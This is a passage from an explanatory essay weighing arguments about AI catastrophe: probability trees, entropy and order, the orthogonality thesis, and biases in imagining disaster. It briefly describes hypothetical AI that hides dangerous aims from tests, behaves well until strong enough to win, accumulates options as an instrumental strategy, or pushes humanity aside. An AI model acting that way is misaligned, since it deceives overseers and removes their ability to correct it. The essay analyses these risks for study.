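| Its aims are dangerous, but the tests reveal them | 40% × 50% = 20% |
| The tests miss its dangerous aims, but people stop it | 40% × 50% × 50% = 10% |
| The tests miss its dangerous aims, and people can't stop it | 40% × 50% × 50% = 10% |

An optimist can say that three things must all go wrong before there is a catastrophe. A pessimist can reply that, to stop the system, people would have to notice the danger in time, agree to act and have a way to shut it down. If each of these has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three is about 51%, so the tree has hardly changed. But the pessimist can now say that three things must all go right to prevent a catastrophe. Both descriptions are accurate, and the chance of catastrophe is still about 10%.

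A common cause can change the answer a great deal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies are in a reckless race. If they are, the chances of dangerous aims, failed tests and a failure to stop the system are 70%, 90% and 90%. If they aren't, each is 10%. On average the three chances are still 40%, 50% and 50%, but the probability of catastrophe is now

0.5 × (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28

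or about 28%. The original tree gives the wrong answer here because it uses the average chances at every stage. Once a system turns out to have dangerous aims, a race is probably under way, so the chance that the tests miss them rises to 80%. If they do miss them, the chance that people can't stop the system is about 89%. Putting these figures into the tree gives 28% again. The race makes several bad things likely to happen together, just as shared competence does with the good things on Soares's list.

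An early failure can also make later ones less likely. If a dangerous system caused a frightening but limited accident soon after its release, people might work much harder to stop it. If that effort cut their chance of failing to stop it from 50% to 20%, the chance of catastrophe in the original tree would fall from 10% to 4%. But an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would give people no such warning.

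## Whether intelligence increases order, and whether that order is good for people

Some people are hopeful about AI because they think intelligence builds order in a universe that tends toward disorder, so more intelligence should mean more of the order that people depend on. Physics offers much stronger support for the claim that intelligence builds order than for the claim that it will be the kind of order people depend on.

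### Order and the second law

Physicists measure disorder by entropy, which depends on how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's overall state. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is

S = k ln W

where W is the number of arrangements and k is a constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Suppose a box contains 100 gas molecules, and each is equally likely to be in either half. The chance that all of them are on the left is 1 in 2^100, or about 1 in 10^30. A gas that starts on the left therefore spreads out and does not gather there again. Counting possibilities gives good probabilities here because the molecules keep colliding, which really does shuffle them.

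According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. Entropy can still fall in one place, making it more ordered, if it rises at least as much somewhere else. For example, freezing a kilogram of water at 0 °C removes 334 kilojoules of heat and lowers the water's entropy by about 1,220 joules per kelvin. To offset that decrease, a freezer in a 20 °C kitchen has to release at least 358 kilojoules of heat into the room.

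The Earth exports entropy too. It receives light from the Sun's surface, at about 6,000 kelvin, and radiates the energy back to space as heat at about 288 kelvin. Entropy is roughly energy divided by temperature, so the outgoing radiation carries about twenty times as much entropy as the incoming light. This allows a large increase in order on the Earth's surface.

In *What Is Life?* (1944), Erwin Schrödinger wrote that an organism avoids decay by taking in order from its surroundings, or "negative entropy", and getting rid of entropy as heat and waste. In an essay for Edge (2023), the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby calls the point about exporting entropy true but far from complete. Sunlight also falls on bare rock, which does not turn into an organism. Natural selection is needed to explain why organisms exist, even though the second law of thermodynamics allows them.

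Low entropy is also different from what people usually mean by order. An Earth with the lowest possible entropy would be frozen solid. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) mentions patchy colloids, tiny particles that can assemble into ordered structures without any bonding forces, because those structures have higher entropy when the particles are crowded.

Handling information has a minimum cost as well. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must release at least

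kT ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules

of heat at room temperature. Before the erasure the memory could hold a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it always holds a 0. That halves the number of possible states, so entropy has to rise elsewhere. The limit is tiny. At that rate, erasing a billion gigabytes would take about as much energy as lifting a small apple two centimetres. Real computers use far more, so the limit is unlikely to hold AI back soon. It is also the same whether the memory held the design for a vaccine or for a nerve gas.

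*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence as the amount of structural work a system does on its surroundings per unit of information it irreversibly processes. It separately measures how much of this work serves a particular goal. The second measure is needed because a system can have a large effect without serving that goal, as a demolition crew would if the goal were to build a street.

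### Knowledge, energy and the "will of the universe"

Pinker thinks the ultimate purpose of life, mind and human effort is to hold back entropy. He thinks it is a mistake to look for somebody to blame for poverty, because poverty is the normal condition when matter does not arrange itself into houses and clothes, and wealth is what needs explaining. In Big Think's *Against chaos*, he says that advances in capturing energy lead to the kind of complexity that improves people's lives. There is good historical evidence for this view. Average life expectancy around the world rose from a little over 30 years in 1900 to over 70 now.

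In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. He says people can achieve any improvement that the laws of physics allow, once they know how. For example, smallpox killed people for thousands of years until doctors learned to vaccinate against it and eventually wiped it out.

Deutsch thinks problems are inevitable and that solving one creates others. If his principle is right, people can learn how to make AI safe, but somebody could still learn how to build a dangerous AI first, and it could kill everyone.

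Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who started the AI company Extropic and, according to Bankless, goes by the name Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) begins with the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, a process in which an outside source of energy drives matter into arrangements that absorb and dissipate more of that energy.

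They conclude that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turns it into entropy. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive products of this process, and want people to follow what they call the "will of the universe". They also oppose central control of technology, because regulators can observe only part of a complicated economy and tend to suppress the variety that lets it adapt.

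This is close to the reverse of Pinker's view. He treats entropy as the enemy and values order that helps people, whereas *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* explains the spread of life by how fast it produces entropy. The notes also don't promise that humans will benefit. The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and some of its members expect intelligence to leave biology behind to reach the stars. The notes do claim that conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones, which would be some comfort if true, but they give no evidence for it.

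*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay, argues that e/acc reads too much into England's mathematics, though it finds no mistake in the mathematics itself. England compared how likely a system is to end up in each of two states. The average energy the system dissipates on the way is only one of four terms in his result. Others depend on how close each state is to thermal equilibrium and how easily the process could run backwards, so a state that dissipates a lot of energy can still be the less likely one.

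Life does not necessarily dissipate more energy anyway. Sunlight that falls on a tree eventually becomes heat, and so does sunlight that falls on bare soil. Mercury gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth, but its radius is only 0.38 times as large. In total it receives

0.38² × 4.6 ≈ 0.7 to 0.38² × 10.6 ≈ 1.5

times as much sunlight as the Earth. It turns that light into heat without having any life at all.

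Even if e/acc were right about the physics, a tendency in nature would not determine what people should want. The critical essay points out that nature also tended to kill infants, and people were right to resist that. If people can choose whether to follow the will of the universe, as they cannot with gravity, that will can't be very strong.

### Keeping options open

In "Causal Entropic Forces" (2013), Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed a more precise link between entropy and intelligence. Ordinary entropy concerns the arrangements a system could be in now. They considered the paths it could follow over some period τ. In simplified form, the causal path entropy of a state X is

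S_c(X, τ) = −k Σ p(path | X) ln p(path | X)

which is large when many different futures are about equally likely. They then calculated what would happen if a force pushed the system towards states with more of this entropy:

F = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

Here T_c sets how strong the push is, and ∇S_c points in the direction in which the path entropy rises fastest.

Their best-known example, described in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), is a cart with a pole on a hinge. Under this force the cart moves back and forth to keep the pole upright, much as a person balances a stick on one hand. It does so because more futures are open to it while the pole is upright, although nobody gave it the goal of balancing the pole. According to *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), the force made a variety of systems behave in apparently intelligent ways.

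Other physicists soon criticised the paper. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, said that its main relations had already appeared a decade earlier in a simpler model, and that its claim about adaptive behaviour was only partly true. Another reply, *Comment* (2013), pointed out that if time advances in small steps and random kicks of the same strength hit the system wherever it is, the possible futures are equally varied from every starting point, so the force is zero. In continuous time, comparing the paths with some reference process might produce a force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer did not specify which process to use.

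A repaired version would still keep options open only for one chosen system. A burglar who collected the keys to every house in town would have many more options, and the residents would be worse off. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* notes that having more options helps an AI to maximise whatever it values, so keeping options open is another convergent instrumental strategy, like acquiring resources. A designer could tell an AI to keep people's options open instead. People might then do well, but that would be because the designer chose to benefit them.

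### A proposed law of increasing function

Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, proposed a new law of nature. It concerns functional information, a measure that the biologist Jack Szostak introduced in 2003. Let F(E_x) be the share of a system's possible configurations that perform some function x at least as well as level E_x. Then

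I(E_x) = −log₂ F(E_x)

Functional information has the same form as Yudkowsky's bits of steering, with a function in place of an agent's preferences. For example, a strand of RNA (a molecule similar to DNA) ten units long has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If only one sequence can do a certain job, it has 20 bits of functional information, and if 1,024 can do it, each has 10 bits.

Szostak showed that functional information could rise in the laboratory. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* explains, he made many strands of RNA, picked out those that attached to a target molecule, mutated them slightly and repeated the process. The functional information of the best strands got closer and closer to the theoretical maximum.

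Wong and colleagues propose a law that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions. They apply it to stars and minerals as well as life. A mineral's function can just be to last. There were about 20 kinds of mineral among the oldest in the universe, and scientists have identified more than 5,900 kinds on Earth. Functional information does not have to increase steadily or permanently, and the increase can stop if, for example, a planet freezes.

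Critics doubt that anyone can test the law. The physicist Sara Walker told Quanta Magazine that she couldn't see what an experiment would look for. Robert Hazen, one of the law's proposers, accepts that nobody can calculate the functional information of most physical objects, or even of a single living cell. He compares the problem to the asteroid belt. Its exact motion is too complicated to calculate, but engineers understand it well enough to fly spacecraft through it. Wong and colleagues speculate that chemical reactions on Saturn's moon Titan may have favoured graphene, a form of carbon that could help to sustain the moon's methane, and they suggest that a planned NASA mission could test this by checking for graphene.

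In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, the biologist Lynch (2025) raises a different objection, that physicists, chemists and geologists have announced new laws of evolution without any apparent awareness of the theory biologists already have. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) reports experiments in which information had to increase as computer programs evolved in a fixed environment, but it adds that past extinctions suggest information may not always have increased in nature.

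Whether order is good for people depends mostly on which function is under selection. HIV needs an enzyme called protease to reproduce. *Emergence of functional information from multivariate correlations* (2021) describes how the enzyme's functional information fell when patients took antiviral drugs, then rose again as the virus became resistant. By this measure the virus recovered its order, which was very bad for the patients.

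Wong and colleagues add that a function may decline if nothing selects for it. Fish that live in dark caves, for example, have often lost their sight. If companies selected AI systems only for speed and profit, the law would give us reason to expect systems to become faster and more profitable, but not kinder.

### Order for whose purposes?

"Order" can mean low entropy, a regular pattern or usefulness for some purpose, and none of these guarantees that people will benefit. Suppose identical factories covered a planet, each making parts for more factories. The planet would be extremely orderly, since a short description would be enough for the whole surface and every machine would do its job well. Designing it would take great intelligence, but people would have nowhere to live.

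Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), holds that, in principle, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. For example, a programmer could reverse the scores in a strong chess program so that it tried to lose. The program would still consider as many moves and look as far ahead.

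There are exceptions. A system can't have a goal too complicated for it to represent, and a system that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Some philosophers raise a deeper objection, that there are moral truths that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, so a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to want what is good. Bostrom replies that a mind might be excellent at planning and prediction but lack whatever it takes to be moved by such truths. Human examples also suggest this, such as a confidence trickster who understands his victims' feelings very well and uses that understanding to rob them.

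The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't show that AI systems are likely to have bad goals. The number of possible goals doesn't show this either, for the same reason. But the thesis does imply that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that an AI will create order that suits people.

In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker draws a similar distinction between being smart and wanting something. He uses it to argue against the fear that a clever AI would want to dominate the world. By the same argument, cleverness alone is no reason to expect that an AI would want to help.

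### What order costs elsewhere

Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment now*, grants that the second law also makes some pollution inescapable, because people who use energy to create order in their bodies and homes must increase entropy elsewhere. This need not hurt anyone if the entropy ends up in space. The harm depends on how much order something builds and who has to live with the waste.

People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. At present, then, the direct heat from human energy use is small. But if energy use on Earth grew by 3% a year for 300 years, it would reach

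20 × 1.03^300 ≈ 140,000 terawatts

which is more than all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Most or all of that energy would end up as heat. People would have every reason to stop long before then, or to move their industry into space, but an AI-run economy that did not need living things might carry on.

Land and materials have a more immediate effect. In *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020) added up the weight of all the solid objects that people have made and still use. In 1900 these objects weighed about 3% as much as all living things. Their weight then doubled roughly every 20 years, and the researchers estimated that it would pass the dry weight of all life, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, in 2020 (plus or minus six years). Including the water in living things moves the date to about 2037. Each week people make new objects that together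 weigh more than everyone on Earth.

Most of this mass is concrete and gravel. It shows how much one intelligent species can rearrange a planet, but we can't judge from weight alone whether the change was good or bad. People made most of it from rocks and minerals rather than directly from living things. Farming and forestry have taken far more from the living world. Plants now weigh about a trillion tonnes, roughly half as much as before people began to farm, and crops make up only about 1% of what remains.

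The weight of the world's mammals shows more clearly who has benefited. These are the estimates by Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass of wild mammals*:

| Group | Weight, including water |
|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 million tonnes |
| People | 390 million tonnes |
| Wild sea mammals | 40 million tonnes |
| Wild land mammals | 20 million tonnes |

Wild land mammals weigh about 2% as much as people and livestock combined, which is about 3 kilograms of wild land mammal for each person. Pet and stray dogs together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals.

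The figure for wild land mammals is uncertain. Greenspoon and colleagues had population counts for only 392 species and used a model for the rest, which gave a likely range of 13 to 38 million tonnes. Critics who used a different method got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. In *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon and colleagues call this estimate unreasonably high and point out that ten species account for about 85% of it. But even 55 million tonnes would be only about 5% of the weight of people and livestock.

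*Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* discusses an estimate that large land mammals, including people and livestock, together weigh more than four times as much as they did before the great extinctions of the last ice age. The figure for the distant past is very uncertain, according to the paper. If the estimate is even roughly right, people have greatly increased the total mass of these mammals while directing most of it to human purposes. Cattle alone weigh about 420 million tonnes, more than all of humanity, but few people would want to live as cattle do.

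### Would smarter minds be kinder?

An optimist can reply that people have become kinder as they have learned more. Knowledge makes it harder to believe that strangers are less than human, and trade makes strangers more useful alive than dead. Pinker also connects the moral philosophies of the Axial Age, around 500 BC, to advances in capturing energy, which gave some people time to think about more than their next meal. If these causes affect any intelligent being, a superintelligence might treat people better than people have treated each other.

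Some evidence supports this. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1800, and almost no government defends it now. People have also sometimes protected animals that could do nothing for them in return. Industrial whaling reduced blue whales to less than a tenth of their earlier number, but in 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling, and most countries complied. White-tailed deer in North America have recovered to roughly their numbers before European colonists arrived.

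However, knowledge and trade have also made cruelty easier. European merchants needed better ships, navigation and credit to carry about 12 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic. The people who passed the first modern animal welfare laws knew much less biology than the companies that now run factory farms. Moral progress is real, but it has often come long after the power to do harm, and usually after a hard political struggle. People who had lost all their power to an AI might not be able to wait or struggle in the same way.

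Another weakness of the argument from trade is that people might not earn enough to live on. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, so an AI that could do every job better than a person might still gain by concentrating on what it did best and leaving other jobs to people. But Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI-run businesses could outbid people for the land and energy they need to stay alive. This could happen if, for example, a person's work was worth $5 a day and those resources were worth $50 a day to a business.

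Something like this happened to working horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts just as well, but tractors and lorries had made their work worth less than their feed. Unlike horses, people can own land and vote, so they could keep a share of the wealth as long as the law protected their property. But if people no longer controlled the police and the courts, they would again depend on the AI's goals.

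The comparison with animals is also unfair to AI in one important respect, because whales had no influence over how humans evolved, while developers can choose what to train their systems on and test them before release.

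## Whether ease of imagining is evidence of likelihood

Many people can picture an AI disaster in detail but struggle to picture a world that AI has made much better. Whether this is evidence of danger depends on why disaster is easier to picture. A nurse who can easily imagine a patient reacting badly to a drug may have seen it happen many times, in which case the ease is good evidence that such reactions are likely. The ease of imagining a robot uprising is weaker evidence, because it probably comes from films.

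### Judging by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) calls this the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common things tend to be easier to remember than rare ones. But in the paper's experiments with 877 people, other influences on memory led to predictable mistakes. For example, K is more common as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Of 152 people who judged K and four other consonants with the same pattern, 105 thought most of the five were more common as the first letter. It is easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third.

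They also asked people how many different committees a group of ten could form. Each committee of two leaves behind a group of eight, so there must be as many committees of eight as of two:

10! / (2! × 8!) = 45

But the median guess was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Pairs are easy to tell apart, while any two committees of eight share at least six members, so they seem much the same. People make a similar guess when they say there are more ways for AI to go wrong than right. Few of them have counted, and they may only be noticing that failures come to mind faster.

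Nobody can remember an AI takeover, so people have to imagine one to judge how likely it is. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe the same problem in judging the risk of an adventurous expedition. The trip can look extremely dangerous if its planners vividly imagine many difficulties they couldn't cope with, however unlikely those are, and safer than it is if some dangers never occur to them.

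### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll then asked 93 students to imagine either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to expect an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

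Some students in both experiments also had to explain why the event might happen, but this made no further difference, so imagining the event seems to have been enough. A person who reads stories about AI disasters for a week should therefore expect disaster to seem more likely afterwards, even if the stories contain no evidence. A week of hopeful stories should have the opposite effect. However, the football result suggests that imagining doesn't change every judgement, and two small experiments with students can't show how large the effect would be for AI.

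Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues showed this in 1985 with 120 students at Arizona State University, who read about a made-up disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture (low energy, muscle aches and bad headaches), and others about symptoms that were hard to picture (a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver). Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

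This could distort judgements about AI in either direction. Someone who tries to picture a wonderful future and fails may lose confidence in it for no good reason. But some dangers are also hard to picture. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow loss of influence to automated companies. It has no obvious villain or moment of defeat, so people may take it less seriously than a robot army. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about a superintelligence using methods no human has thought of, which nobody can picture in advance.

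Asking people for many examples of something can also make them less convinced of it. In one experiment, people who recalled twelve occasions when they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled twelve occasions when they hadn't been. Finding twelve was hard, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. An audience asked to think of twenty good futures might likewise become more pessimistic. Psychologists still disagree about this, and some later work suggests that the number of examples people recall matters more than how easily they recall them.

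### Long lists and missing branches

Writers on AI risk often list several ways a disaster could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler studied the effect of such lists in "Support Theory" (1994). In one of their experiments, people estimated the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes, and the average answer was 58%. Other people gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for all other natural causes, which adds up to 73%, even though these three categories cover the same deaths as "natural causes".

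Tversky and Koehler explain this by supposing that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has some amount of support, s, in a person's mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A consists of A₁ and A₂, naming the parts can add support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Suppose "an AI disaster" has a support of 20 and "no disaster" has 80, which gives a disaster a probability of 20%. If a speaker instead describes an engineered plague, a war and a seizure of power, with supports of 12, 10 and 8, the total support for disaster is 30 and its probability rises to about 27%. An optimist could raise the support for "no disaster" in the same way, by listing ways people might prevent one.

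The people who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave higher estimates, and these were closer to the truth, since more than 90% of American deaths are due to natural causes. A list can remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, but it can also mislead them if they forget the ones it leaves out. The experiment can't show which effect a list of AI disasters has.

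A detailed story can seem more likely than a general event that includes it, though it can't be. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average answer was about 0.14%. Others estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and their average was about 0.47%. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. Each detail in a story about AI can likewise make it more convincing while making it less likely to come true exactly as told. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that stories about purple whales shouldn't count for much, and the same applies to stories about AI disasters.

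Giving a probability for each item can reverse the effect of a list. In seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people lowered their estimate of an outcome's likelihood when they learned the probabilities of the separate paths to it. Each path must be less likely than the outcome itself, and the small numbers seem to affect how people judge the total. A speaker who frightens an audience by naming ten routes to disaster may therefore reassure it by adding that each has a 2% chance.

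People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with a fault tree, a branching diagram of the possible causes of a failure. Their tree for a car that won't start had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine faults and vandalism, plus one for all other problems. People who saw the whole tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems".

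The researchers showed some people a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. People had given those three branches 39% in the full tree, so the share for all other problems should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%. When the researchers instead removed the branches for the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults, the share should have been 61.1%, but people gave 22.7%. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake, although they must have known about the missing causes.

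People on both sides can overlook possibilities that are missing from a list. Cappelen and colleagues describe four ways for humanity to survive, and a reader who finds weaknesses in all four may give too little thought to a fifth. A company that checks its AI system against a list of known dangers may be too confident once the system passes. The mechanics could have gone back to their workshops to find out how often ignitions fail, but there is no comparable set of past AI disasters to check.

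### Why bad outcomes may be more varied

The experiments so far concern mistakes in judgement, but failure could also be easier to imagine because bad outcomes really do differ more from each other. Hans Alves, Alex Koch and Christian Unkelbach argue for something close to this in "Why Good Is More Alike Than Bad" (2017). On many scales, the good values lie between two bad extremes, much as Aristotle said of virtue. Soup can be too salty or too bland, and a parent can be too strict or too lax. Two healthy people must have similar body temperatures, while one sick person may have a fever and another hypothermia.

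The same researchers had already tested whether people see good things as more alike. In experiments published with Tobias Krüger in 2016, people arranged words on a screen so that similar ones were close together. They placed positive words closer together than negative words. They did the same with words they had chosen themselves and with descriptions of their own experiences.

Variety grows quickly when several scales matter at once. Suppose that a society depends on five things, each of which can be too low, about right or too high. There are then

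3^5 = 243

combinations, and only one of them has everything about right. A novelist who wanted to write about this society would have 242 kinds of trouble to choose from and a single kind of success.

But suppose that each of the five is about right 90% of the time, too low 5% of the time and too high 5% of the time, and that they are independent. The chance that all five are about right is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

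or 59%. The most likely of the 242 kinds of trouble, in which just one thing is wrong in one direction, has a chance of only 0.05 × 0.9^4 ≈ 3.3%. So success can be both the least varied outcome and the most common. Something like this is true of body temperature. There are far more fatal temperatures than healthy ones, but most people are at a healthy temperature on most days because their bodies keep correcting it.

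Alves, Koch and Unkelbach also think good things are more common than bad ones in everyday life. Most people meet many polite strangers, who are all polite in much the same way, and a few rude ones, who are rude in different ways. If so, people often see cases in which the more varied kind of outcome is the rarer one.

Their work therefore supports the claim that there are more kinds of failure than of success, at least on the scales they describe. Some other scales have only one bad end, such as the number of mistakes a surgeon makes. Their work doesn't support the claim that failure is more likely. It may also partly explain why people think there are so few good futures. Good futures might seem fewer than they are because they are so alike, as committees of eight did.

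### Why good futures are hard to describe

In "Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly" (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, says that descriptions of ideal societies usually sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because conflict is most of what makes a story interesting, and a utopia is supposed to have less of it. They sound homogeneous because a writer has to describe some particular way of life, and readers then imagine everyone living it. They sound alien because people are attached to much of the life they know, and a big enough improvement would change it.

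Each of these problems could make a good future sound worse than it would be. A utopia need not be dull to live in, since people could still fall in love, compete at chess and argue about music. If everyone were free to choose how to live, their lives would vary, but a writer can't easily show that variety in a few pages. A farmer in 1700 would have been delighted to hear that almost all children would one day live to grow up, but he might have been much less pleased to hear that most people would leave the land and spend their days looking at screens.

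Moorhouse and MacAskill partly avoid these problems by keeping their "common-sense utopia" general, without everyday details such as what people there eat. The description is appealing, but it gives readers little to picture.

How hard it is to imagine success also depends on how good the future has to be. If success only means that people survive, it is easy to imagine, because tomorrow could be much like today. Modest improvements, such as a world without malaria, are easy to imagine too. Failure is clearly easier to imagine only when compared with a future far better than the present. Being unable to describe a utopia is therefore almost no evidence about how likely AI is to kill everyone.

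If people can't picture a good future, that might still do some harm, because they may put less effort into bringing one about. Imagining something can influence what people do. In one experiment, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

### Biases that favour optimism

People usually expect their own plans to succeed, which they wouldn't do if they always found failure easier to imagine. In 1980, the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to have good experiences, such as owning a home, and less likely to have bad ones, such as a heart attack. Most people in a group can't have a below-average risk if the risks are spread fairly evenly.

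People are similarly optimistic about their own plans. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Even when they estimated how long it would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, their average answer was 49 days. The researchers found that people tend to think about how the work will proceed and pay little attention to how late they finished similar projects. People were less optimistic about when others would finish.

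The leaders of an AI company may be prone to this kind of optimism because they are planning their own project, while outsiders may not be. This could partly explain why the two groups disagree, though it doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

Lack of experience can also make people too relaxed about a risk. Humanity has never gone extinct, and nobody would be left to remember it if it did. Before 2020, many governments gave little attention to pandemics despite years of expert warnings, and few people could remember one that had closed their own schools.

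In principle, there is an exact way to decide how much the ease of imagining a disaster should count. It is evidence of danger only to the extent that people would find disaster easier to imagine if AI were dangerous than if it were safe:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(ease | dangerous) / P(ease | safe)

Suppose someone puts the chance of disaster at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. He believes that there is an 80% chance he would find disaster easier to imagine if AI were dangerous, but that, because of films and the dullness of utopias, there is a 70% chance he would find it easier even if AI were safe. The odds become

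(1/9) × (0.8/0.7) ≈ 0.127

which is a probability of about 11%, so his estimate hardly changes. If the chance were only 20% when AI was safe, his estimate would rise to about 31%. Nobody has measured either figure for AI. But films about killer robots were popular long before anyone could build a dangerous AI, which is a good reason to think that the two figures are close together.

### Optimists and pessimists on one podcast

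It is hard to observe what people can imagine, but easier to study the reasons they give in public. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests said about AI on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a series of long interviews, in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Of the 209 conclusions it found on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

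They then grouped the arguments by causal mechanism, meaning the steps by which one thing is supposed to lead to another. Although there were fewer optimistic conclusions, there were more optimistic mechanisms:

| Question | Optimistic mechanisms (arguments using them) | Pessimistic mechanisms (arguments using them) |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly could AI become decisively powerful? | 8 (21) | 5 (35) |
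| Can people engineer an AI's motives and keep control? | 12 (29) | 8 (35) |
| Is the danger human misuse or AI acting on its own? | 2 (12) | 7 (16) |
| Is advanced AI humanity's protector or its successor? | 7 (20) | 6 (16) |
| Is it too early for precautions, or already late? | 9 (19) | 6 (13) |
| Total | 38 (101) | 32 (115) |

Each pessimistic mechanism appeared in about 3.6 arguments on average, and each optimistic one in about 2.7, so the pessimists repeated each other more. This would surprise anyone who expected more variety in the pessimistic stories. But many of the 38 optimistic mechanisms are reasons why a catastrophe won't happen, such as the time it takes to build data centres or the chance that rival AI systems will hold each other back, rather than different kinds of good future. A catastrophe that needs many steps won't happen if any one of them fails, so optimists have many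 different reasons to give.

The most common pessimistic mechanism in the interviews, with 14 arguments from 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence would push humanity aside. Koçak and colleagues' summary of it includes a counting argument, that most possible goals have no place for humans. The claim that complex systems need many things to go right and can fail when one goes wrong appears only once, as does the hopeful claim that AI continues life's resistance to entropy. These two claims may still be correct, but they were not what most guests disagreed about.

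Some guests accused the other side of judging likelihood by what comes easily to mind. In two arguments, guests attributed the fear of AI to a century of fiction about robots taking over. In six arguments on the pessimistic side, guests said that people don't feel the danger, partly because no such catastrophe has happened before. Both claims could be true of different people.

Koçak and colleagues also looked for the points where opposing arguments first diverge. About 40% of these points were about what causes what, 26% were forecasts and only 19% were about present facts. For example, they compared Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence forever. The two disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could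 undo the damage done by bad ones, and whether people's record of finding countermeasures is any guide when there may be no second chance. People can study these questions without asking which outcome is easier to imagine.

The sample has limits. Fridman chose the guests, many of whom are well-known researchers or company founders, and some appeared several times. Koçak and colleagues counted conclusions, so one guest could add several. An argument from 2018 that superintelligence was nowhere in sight counts as much as one from 2026. The figures don't show what experts in general believe, let alone how likely a catastrophe is.

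Two language models independently summarised each guest's views and extracted the arguments, and a third compared the results and selected what to keep. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the guest never stated and the models added. Two doctoral students checked 200 arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with the models' summaries, so they couldn't have noticed anything the summaries left out.

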